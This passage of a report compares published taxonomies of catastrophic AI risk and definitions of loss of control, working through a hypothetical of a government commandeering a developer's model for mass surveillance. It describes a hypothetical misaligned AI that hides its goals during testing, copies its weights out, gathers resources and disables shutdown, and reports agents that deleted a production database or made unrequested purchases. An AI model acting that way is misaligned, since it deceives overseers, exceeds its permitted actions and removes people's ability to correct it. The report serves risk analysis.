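# Classifying catastrophic AI risks: state misuse of developers and loss of control

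## What is a catastrophic AI threat model?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, economic ruin or the lasting loss of a population's ability to govern itself. Most work on the subject concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, such as writing text and computer code. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, the governments that attended set up a recurring scientific review of the risks. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was written with guidance from more than 100 experts and sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Companies, legislators and academics have drawn up other lists, which differ from this one and from each other. For example, they differ on how to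 classify a government's use of a company's AI models against its own citizens.

Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and AI companies report that state-associated groups use it in cyberattacks. There is no comparable evidence about AI catastrophes, yet people need to prepare before the first one happens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks), calls this an evidence dilemma. Researchers respond by reasoning forward from what AI systems might become able to do, and the result is a threat model.

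### How large a harm counts

Published thresholds for "catastrophic" vary widely. California set a low one in Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on the most capable AI models. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

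OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with such laws, uses the same figures. OpenAI also has its own safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. This policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher bar. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

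Academic writers set the threshold higher still. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a harm catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, and humanity can still recover. They call a harm existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) uses "catastrophe" only for existential harms. He adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship.

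The two definitions clearly differ in scale, but what they cover matters more for what follows. California's definition counts casualties and dollar losses within one incident, while Ord's can also include a political outcome that unfolds over years and has no obvious death toll.

### What a threat model contains

Bales defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. For example, a threat model for an AI-caused pandemic would set out who wants to release a pathogen, which step in making one stops them today, how an AI model would get them past that step, and why public health authorities would fail to contain the outbreak. The claim that "AI could cause a pandemic" is too general to be a threat model because it doesn't specify a mechanism. Setting out each step shows defenders where they could intervene and lets sceptics dispute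 specific parts of the argument.

Developers use such accounts to decide what to test. Shah and colleagues describe a procedure for analyzing deliberate harm. Analysts ask what the AI system can do, what kinds of people or groups might exploit it and what they would do with it. They then write realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to harm and estimate the damage. The developer can use these descriptions to test its models for the capabilities those pathways require.

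Bales's own threat model shows how the parts fit together. It consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment; these harms will interact to do far more damage than they would separately; and the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. In one such interaction, automation raises unemployment and inequality, the resulting unrest weakens government, and the weakened government copes badly with cyberattacks and disinformation. A critic could accept the first claim and still reject the second, for example because AI might strengthen the state's capacity to respond, a possibility that Bales acknowledges and sets aside.

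The argument is also conditional. Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to respond, and that AI agents do not pursue goals without limit. He applies these assumptions only to the starting point and drops them when he describes where the crisis could end. He also does not claim that the outcome is likely. He compares the exercise to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention. A threat model can therefore give a sound account of how a catastrophe could happen even if its probability is very uncertain.

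### Misuse, misalignment and power concentration

A *developer* is a company or project, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), that trains the most capable AI models. California's law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

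*Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask. For example, a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure is misusing it.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny, even though it "knows", in a broad sense, that they are wrong. They distinguish misalignment from mistakes, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

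*Power concentration* means that a small group gains power that no one else can check, as when a ruling party alone commands an automated army. Much of the confusion between lists of AI risks comes from mixing outcomes like this one with causes such as misuse and misalignment.

Reducing misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse, because the more faithfully a system follows instructions, the more it can do for someone who gives it harmful ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think some approaches to alignment would, in principle, not increase this risk, but that reducing the danger from aligned AI will take robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance.

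Definitions of misuse differ on whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. Grey and Segerie define it as humans intentionally deploying AI to cause harm, whether or not the developer objects, and they include nation states and corporations among the possible culprits. Both definitions cover a hacker who breaks a company's terms of service to cause harm, but they can differ when the developer has agreed to the harmful use. It is also unclear what the developer's "intent" is when it agrees only because the law compels it.

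### Four questions and two cases

Any classification of AI catastrophes answers at least one of four questions.

- **Who acts?** The answer may be a person, an AI system, or so many people and systems that no single one bears responsibility.
- **Is the harm intended?** This separates an attack from an accident, though only after the classifier has decided whose intentions matter. Bales files an AI system that competently pursues a bad goal under accidents, because no human meant the harm; Shah and colleagues treat the same system as an adversary.
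- **By what path does the harm come?** A path may run through a pathogen, a cyberattack or a police force, and it may take days or decades.
- **Who holds power at the end?** Power may rest with a few people, with AI systems, or with much the same people as before, as after a pandemic that kills millions and leaves governments standing.

A hypothetical case shows how the answers combine. The elected head of a government orders a developer to remove the contract terms and trained-in refusals that block the use of its model for mass surveillance. The developer complies, and the government uses the model to read private messages, identify opposition organisers and direct police operations. That work once needed thousands of officials, some of whom would have refused. The head of government loses the next election, ignores the result and stays in office.

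In a contrasting case, training gives an AI system a goal that nobody intended. The system behaves well during testing, copies its weights to computers outside the developer's control, gathers money and access, and then disables the institutions that could shut it down.

| Question | The head of government stays in office | The AI system takes power |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The head of government, with the developer and the remaining officials complying | The AI system |
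| Is the harm intended? | Yes, by a person; the model does as it is told | Not by any person; the system pursues an aim of its own |
| By what path? | An order to the developer, then surveillance and automated policing, then refusal to leave office | Concealment during testing, escape, accumulation of resources, disabling of human control |
| Who holds power at the end? | One person and a small circle | The AI system |

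The two cases have similarities that the table doesn't show. In both, citizens lose the means to correct what is happening, and the decisive change is that someone or something no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse. Whether the first case also counts as a loss of control depends on whose control the definition refers to, and definitions vary.

Thresholds also separate the two cases. California's list of incident types includes the AI system's escape, so a risk of that kind would qualify once the foreseeable toll of a single incident passed 50 people or $1 billion. The head of government might never cause an incident of the required size or type. The law also excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, which in an American version of the story could cover the early steps but probably not the refusal to leave office. Both cases can qualify under Ord's definition,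 though the head of government's case depends on whether the harm is permanent. A regime that collapsed after ten years and gave way to free elections would be a disaster for the country without destroying humanity's long-term potential. The case would qualify if AI-run surveillance and policing let the regime last indefinitely and spread its rule across the world.

### Why lists disagree when the facts do not

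Bales classifies AI risks in two ways within one paper. He groups the harms that AI may cause by origin, as misuse, accidents or systemic harms, which arise from the actions of many agents with no single one at fault. He also groups the ways events might end, as extreme power concentration, systemic control loss (in which AI systems make society's central decisions without human direction) or AI takeover.

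The head of government's case is misuse when grouped by origin and power concentration when grouped by outcome, while the escaped AI system is an accident by origin and a takeover by outcome. Two cases can also share a category in one grouping but not in the other. If a handful of firms and countries grow overwhelmingly powerful because only they can afford the best AI, and none of them planned it, that is a systemic harm by origin but power concentration by outcome, like the head of government's case. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with AI help is misusing a model, as the head of government is, but the outcome belongs in a different category because a pandemic need not put anyone in charge.

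Two researchers could therefore agree on every event and motive in all four cases and still disagree about how much of the danger comes from misuse and how much from power concentration. A list that mixes causes and results makes the problem worse. Grey and Segerie sort by cause, but they place power concentration under systemic risks, which they describe as threats that no single actor intended. The head of government did intend to stay in office. The case fits their definition of misuse, but power concentration, the label that best describes its result, is listed under systemic risks. They acknowledge that their categories overlap, and Shah and colleagues likewise say that their own risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

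Evidence could resolve some disagreements about the head of government, such as whether a developer's staff would comply with such an order, or whether a model can direct a police force well enough to replace reluctant officers. Whether the case belongs under misuse or power concentration, however, depends on what the list is for. Shah and colleagues group together dangers that need similar countermeasures, which is a sensible rule for a company deciding which safeguards to build. The same rule leads them to exclude structural risks from their paper, partly because a developer can do little about them alone.

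## How do the main published lists divide the risks?

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous by whether the danger was intended or came from mistakes or the system's environment, and by whether it arose before or after the system went into use. In 2019 two AI governance researchers, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, divided the risks into the familiar categories of accidents and misuse and a third category, structure. Structure covered harm that grows out of competition and institutions, with no single person or company responsible.

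Most later lists keep some version of these headings and differ over what to add and where to draw the lines. A hard case for all of them is a head of government who orders a developer to lift its limits on surveillance, then loses an election and stays in office. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division, this is misuse because a person intended it. Structure might still help explain why the developer gave in, for example if it feared losing its government contracts to a rival.

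### Sorting by cause

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of catastrophe and match each to a kind of cause. They wrote the overview for a general audience at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

Malicious use is the intentional source of risk, and includes bioterrorism, propaganda and the deliberate release of AI agents that nobody controls. The AI race is the structural source, because companies and armies skip safety precautions when they think their rivals might. Organizational risks are accidental, and include leaked models and weak safety cultures. Rogue AIs are the internal source, because the risk comes from the system's own goals. A rogue AI might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, drift from its original goals, seek power or deceive the people overseeing it.

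The AI race is the least obvious of these, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain it with a military example. A leader might believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. A leader who sees the war as a fight for survival may find the 10% risk acceptable. If the other side's leader reasons the same way, both countries take a risk that neither wanted.

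Hendrycks and colleagues' list would put a head of government who misuses AI under malicious use. Their chapter on that category includes the concentration of power, which they call "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. They describe how a government with a reasonable fear of AI-assisted terrorism could overcorrect by increasing surveillance and keeping the best AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could lead to a totalitarian regime. With AI, the regime would not need millions of willing officials. AI could also help it survive the death of a dictator, a moment when such regimes have been vulnerable.

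The specific remedies in the chapter are better suited to bottom-up misuse: stronger biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous systems, software that detects unusual behaviour, and legal liability for developers. A government that can give orders to a developer could easily get around access restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues do want strong checks and balances on whoever controls AI, but they describe these as part of an ideal outcome and don't explain how to build them. One of their remedies for the AI race is public control of general-purpose AI, which would give a head of government who wanted to abuse the models easier access to them.

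If the government had instead stolen the model weights, the theft would fall under organizational risks, where Hendrycks and colleagues list theft by malicious actors. The surveillance would fall under malicious use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar structure with fewer headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The head of government fits under malicious use. But that heading is broad enough to cover both a government and a criminal gang, so a reader who wants to know which of them worries the experts has to look at the details under it.

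### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* ("a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), by Critch and Russell (2023) of the University of California, Berkeley, took a more formal approach. It borrowed from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. Each question in a fault tree has answers that cover all the possibilities, so every case fits at least one of them.

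Critch and Russell point out that completeness alone is worth little. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be complete, and useless. They chose questions about accountability because the answers suggest where to look for new risks and which policies might work. The tree has five questions:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm is "diffusion of responsibility" (Type 1).
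2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is "bigger than expected" (Type 2), as when a research prototype leaks.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected" (Type 3). One example is an email assistant that learns to make its users anxious and distrustful because anxious users accept more of its suggestions.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is "willful indifference" (Type 4).
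5. Were they mainly state actors, meaning people acting on behalf of a government body? If not, it is "criminal weaponization" (Type 5). If so, it is "state weaponization" (Type 6).

Diffusion of responsibility covers some of the largest disasters in the paper. In one story, disaster develops without any company planning it or any single system breaking down. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until mining, freight and manufacturing can run without people. By the time everyone agrees that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

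The head of government's case ends, oddly, at the tree's fourth question, as willful indifference. The developer is a single company that expected its model to matter. It knew the danger, since it had trained the model to refuse mass surveillance, but it didn't intend to harm anyone. Critch and Russell describe willful indifference as harm that creators knowingly allow as a side effect of seeking something else, such as profit or influence. That description fits a developer that gave in to protect its revenue, but not one that fought the order in court and lost.

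Yet their summary of state weaponization, which covers AI that states deploy in war, civil war or law enforcement, closely matches what the head of government did. The mismatch arises because the questions are about the AI's creators, while the summary is about its users. They lead to the same classification when a government trains its own model to use against its opponents, but not when it takes over a model that a company built for other purposes. Engineers who strip out a model's refusals on official orders could be seen as creating a new system for the state, but the case would count as state weaponization under the questions only if those engineers intended harm.

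Critch and Russell's remedies have a similar gap. They suggest that defences against criminals could also work against states that lack strong AI laboratories. One is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that an attacker can't separate its useful part from a built-in safety check. They consider the best current methods too inefficient to be practical. Even a perfect version would not stop a government with legal authority over the developer, because the developer has the unscrambled original. For states with strong laboratories, they concentrate on preventing war through AI that helps countries negotiate and ways of sharing control over powerful systems. Shared control could in principle give a court or legislature a say over the model, but they discuss it as a way for rival parties to avoid conflict.

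### Sorting by who the adversary is

Dafoe also co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 paper with Shah and colleagues. It keeps misuse and structural risks, has a category for mistakes, and adds misalignment. They deliberately define these areas by abstract features, such as which actor has bad intent, rather than by subjects such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. Structural risks come from incentives and culture.

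Shah and colleagues treat a hostile AI system like an untrusted employee and limit what it can access, because it already operates inside the company and can't be screened out as a hostile user can. They leave mistakes out of the paper because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe accidents much less likely than severe misuse or misalignment. They also expect some cases to combine misuse and misalignment. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, and the developer would then need defences against both.

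The head of government's case has two answers here, depending on the developer. If the developer objects and a court compels it to comply, the government is a user causing harm against the developer's intent, which is misuse. If the developer agrees, none of the four definitions fits well:

- It isn't misuse, because the developer's intent and the user's are the same.
- It isn't misalignment, because the model does what both of them want.
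- It isn't a mistake, because the harm is deliberate.
- It isn't a structural risk either. Shah and colleagues reserve that term for harms that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented, and a different decision by the head of government would have prevented this one.

Shah and colleagues never claimed to cover everything, so a gap does not refute them, but it does affect the safeguards. Their defences against misuse include training a model to refuse, monitoring its users, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted customers and securing the weights. The developer operates all of these. In the head of government's case, the harm begins with an order to switch them off, and a government agency is the kind of customer that would pass vetting.

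### Sorting by scenario

Two lists from 2026 start from imagined futures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a 20,000-word essay on 26 January, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks the reader to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears around 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they work ten times as fast as everyone else. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

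- **Autonomy risks:** the country has hostile aims of its own.
- **Misuse for destruction:** the country follows instructions, and terrorists use it to do far more damage than they could alone.
- **Misuse for seizing power:** a dictator or a rogue company controls the country and uses it to dominate the world.
- **Economic disruption:** the country is peaceful but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
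- **Indirect effects:** the changes it brings are so fast that they destabilise society.

Splitting misuse in two is an improvement for this report's purpose. Terrorists and dictators both want an obedient AI, but a terrorist needs it to succeed only once, while a dictator needs it to work for years and replace people who might refuse. The head of government belongs in the category of misuse for seizing power. The fit is imperfect because Amodei describes an actor who built the AI and wants to control the whole world, whereas the head of government commandeered a model and took control of one country.

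Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that independent testers check the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds. Amodei discusses state abuse of AI separately, under civil liberties, where he warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and that AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information.

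It makes sense to treat the two separately, because testers can measure how much a model helps a hacker, but a test before release reveals little about who will command the model afterwards. Someone who read only the list of tests would therefore miss the risk of misuse by a head of government.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* in July 2026. Barak (2026) imagines that the transition to advanced AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and sorts the possible explanations into five overlapping groups. He stresses that the views are his own.

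The families are catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power among a few humans, a geopolitical shift toward authoritarianism, and a catch-all that he calls a "hot mess". His misuse family focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the head of government belongs in the concentration of power family, which has two branches. In one, AI makes a small class so rich that it also gains most of the political power. In the other, people use AI to turn a democracy into an authoritarian state.

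As an example of the authoritarian branch, Barak says that tax officials told to pursue a government's opponents might leak the plan or resign, while AI systems would not. He adds that existing laws did not anticipate AI-driven surveillance, that legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, and that people with access to the best models could gain a large political advantage.

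The geopolitical family covers the danger that a foreign dictatorship gains so much from AI that it can control or pressure the democracies. If a foreign government stole an American developer's weights and used them to dominate other countries, Barak's list would classify that separately from the head of government's case, even though both involve a state using a company's model for its own ends.

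A hot mess has no single cause. Barak compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict none of the parties had intended. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. An AI-assisted terrorist attack then frightens the US government into stopping the general release of new models, so the best systems serve only AI research and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own, and one side eventually decides to strike first while it has the advantage.

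The catch-all makes the list complete, and Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely belong in it. But almost any story could fit this category. The label "hot mess" is not a threat model in Bales's sense, but Barak's example is, because it sets out particular steps. The example also resembles the head of government's case, since a frightened government that reserves the best models for itself and a few companies creates one of the conditions for a seizure of power.

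Barak's practical reason for keeping the families apart is that a remedy for one can worsen another. Restricting powerful models to trusted users may help against bioterrorism, but wide access helps citizens, journalists and oversight bodies keep a government in check. He calls this the tension between control and distribution, and thinks neither extreme would work.

### Two alternatives to a flat list

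Some researchers doubt that a single set of headings is enough to classify the risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI by how they unfold. A decisive risk arrives in one overwhelming event, such as an AI takeover, while an accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes the catastrophe. This division is based on timing rather than on who is at fault, so it can apply to any of the causes above.

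The head of government's case has features of both. Surveillance and automated policing weaken the opposition over months or years, and then the refusal to leave office decides the outcome within days. However, an accumulative risk usually involves many disruptions that nobody coordinates, while in this case one person directs them all.

Chin (2025), of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes six risks along seven dimensions in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. The table gives the profiles of three.

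| Dimension | What it records | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means the harm | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both create the risk | Humans | AI | Variable |
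| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting | Single agent | Single agent | Several agents |
| Linearity | Whether events follow a direct chain or involve feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalized | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one | First-order | First-order | Variable |

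Profiles make it easy to see what two risks share, but assigning them takes a good deal of judgement, as Chin acknowledges. Chin describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as variable in the paper's discussion, but the summary table lists the risk as competent and first-order. It is also hard to see why a weapon that kills bystanders should count as having an internalized reach.

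Chin's second tool is a causal pathway, which runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In between, AI comes into wide use because it works well, people lose jobs that could support them, and they can no longer pay for basic needs. Chin sees little chance of stopping this pathway at its start because most people want capable AI. The useful measures come later and involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Chin calls these accounts "risk pathways" and avoids "threat model", which implies an attacker in cybersecurity.

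Chin also gives a historical parallel for each risk, but different lists can use the same event to illustrate different risks. Chin's parallel for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe about $1 trillion off US share values within minutes. Critch and Russell use the crash to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it in their chapter on the AI race to show how automated weapons could start a war by accident.

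For sudden loss of control, where an AI system rapidly overpowers humanity, Chin chose the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973 as a parallel. The armed forces overthrew an elected president, ended 46 years of democratic rule and began a dictatorship that lasted 17 years. Chin uses the coup to show that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with different aims, and that this is hard to reverse. Chin notes that humans carried out the whole coup. It resembles the head of government case at least as closely as it resembles a rogue AI.

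Chin's six risks nevertheless do not include the head of government's case. AI-enabled surveillance that supports authoritarian regimes appears in a short passage after the discussion of weapons, as an example of a risk with similar dimensions and a very different pathway. The head of government's case and a nerve gas attack are both intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear and first-order. The main difference between them is who holds power at the end, which none of the seven dimensions covers. A pathway could show this difference. The hazard would be a model that can read and sort millions of private messages, the event would be the refusal to accept an election result, and the consequence would be that citizens can no longer remove their government.

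### Where the head of government's case lands

| List | Sorting principle | Where the case lands |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Intention, accident or surrounding structure | Misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Kind of cause | Malicious use, as "top-down" misuse |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | Accountability of the AI's creators | Willful indifference by the questions; state weaponization by the description |
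| Kasirzadeh | How the catastrophe unfolds over time | Partly accumulative, partly decisive |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Which actor has bad intent | Misuse if the developer objects; no clear category if it agrees |
| Chin (2025) | Seven dimensions and a causal pathway | No entry of its own; a brief mention beside weapons |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Malice, malfunction or systemic effect | Malicious use |
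| Amodei (January 2026) | Who directs a very capable AI, and to what end | Misuse for seizing power |
| Barak (July 2026) | Scenarios for a bad outcome | Concentration of power, authoritarian branch |

Five of the nine lists have a clear place for the case: Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Hendrycks and colleagues, the international report, Amodei, and Barak. Three split it, and Chin's six risks leave it out. But the five disagree about what kind of problem it is. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it alongside bioterrorism, and Barak discusses it alongside extreme inequality of wealth. A comparison of how much attention each list gives to "misuse" would therefore include the case of the head of government for Hendrycks and colleagues but not for Barak.

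Kasirzadeh's division splits the case by timing. The other two splits arise because Critch and Russell, like Shah and colleagues, refer to the intentions of whoever made the AI. How they classify the case therefore depends on facts about the developer that the public might never learn, such as whether it resisted the order. If the same government had stolen the weights, the case would clearly be misuse under Shah and colleagues' definition, although its citizens would be under the same surveillance.

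## What counts as loss of control, and who loses it?

The head of government takes control from the developer and then from the voters, while the AI system follows instructions throughout. Definitions of loss of control differ on whether this counts and on how hard it must be to regain control.

### Four definitions

In the 2026 international report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" left it unclear whether cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly counted. The new definition includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such events, adopts the 2026 definition because it excludes lesser failures.

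The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a lower bar. It refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't require the loss to last or do much harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a literal reading would cover events that have already happened. In one, a coding agent wiped a production database after its user told it to change nothing. In another, an OpenAI agent bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market.

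They propose grading loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt whatever it has already set off.

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. It falls below about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national-level emergencies.
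- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues count only bounded and strict cases as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate their economic cost. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict.

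Their measurements are less precise than their definitions because they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. As a result, their graph can't distinguish a brief, expensive disaster from a cheaper one that nobody can stop. They also left human disempowerment out of the report because it is so uncertain.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose control of AI, but doesn't set a threshold for when they have lost it. One route is "erosion of control", in which people hand over control gradually, through decisions that each seem sensible at the time. This resembles Critch and Russell's story of automated companies that outcompete the rest until switching them off would do too much harm. As operations become too fast and complex for people to manage, companies need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills to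 take over again. Armed forces face the same pressure because a force without AI would be outmatched.

One person can also cause a loss of control on purpose by releasing a powerful AI agent without safeguards. The accidental route is through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year, and safeguards might not keep up.

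Misuse can cause loss of control, because people can give up control deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that loss of control can be intentional, for example if people choose to release highly autonomous systems. A terrorist who released a self-copying agent would first misuse it and then lose control of it. The head of government, by contrast, keeps control of the model throughout. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but they discuss this under competition between states, separately from loss of control.

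### The developer, the state and humanity

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to someone, so one group can lose it while another keeps it. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts the things they rely on to reach their goals.

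A developer under government orders may still have skilled engineers and a working off switch, but it no longer decides what its model is for. The company has lost control by Chin and colleagues' definition, whether the government acts through a contract, a legal order or a seizure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also defines loss of control in terms of developers, who lose it when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That definition would cover a case where officials copied the weights and ran the model themselves, but the review would exclude it because it only examines systems that work against human oversight without any human intending it.

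Under other definitions, this case is not loss of control. Bengio and colleagues require the model to be outside "anyone's control", but the head of government controls it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which loss of control occurs when an AI system breaks its authorised limits and its human operator can't stop the harm or restore a safe state. Once the government has taken over, its officials are the operators and set the limits.

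The state can lose control too. An army might depend so heavily on automated defences that its government couldn't switch them off without leaving the country exposed. The government would still own the system but would have lost much of its power to decide how to use it. Institutions within a state can also lose control to each other. When the head of government refuses to leave office, the executive gains power and the courts and the legislature lose the ability to restrain it.

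Humanity as a whole loses control only if no person or group can direct what happens. This definition excludes a worldwide dictatorship run by one person with obedient AI, because a human would still be in charge even though billions of people would have no say in their future.

| Definition | Whose control matters | Does commandeering a developer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Anyone's | No |
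| EU code of practice | Humans' | No, if control by any human is enough |
| Stix and colleagues | Humans', with severe harm that is hard to stop | No, because the model does what officials want |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Humans' | No; they treat it as a danger from states |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator's | No, once officials are the operators |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* | The developer's | Yes in its wording, if officials run the model; outside the cases it studies |
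| Chin and colleagues | That of whichever person or group is in question | Yes for the developer, no for the head of government |

The developer's loss of control matters less to most people than what the government does next. If a court ordered a company to stop its model from helping with a massacre, the company would also lose control in Chin and colleagues' sense, and nearly everyone would be glad. A company's loss of control is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is under way.

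### How a state could slip away from its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to take it. The paper applies this argument to the economy, culture and the state.

They start from the observation that governments serve people partly because they need them. Elections are the visible reason. A less obvious one is that states depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictatorship needs people to run its police. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can afford to pay less attention to their citizens. AI could weaken this dependence in every state, in the following steps:

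1. **Governments adopt AI.** They fear falling behind other countries, and AI is faster and cheaper than officials. It also doesn't take bribes or challenge orders out of personal conviction, as long as the government can control it.
2. **Tax revenue shifts.** As AI does more of the economy's work, more of the state's income comes from AI profits. The state then has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them productive.
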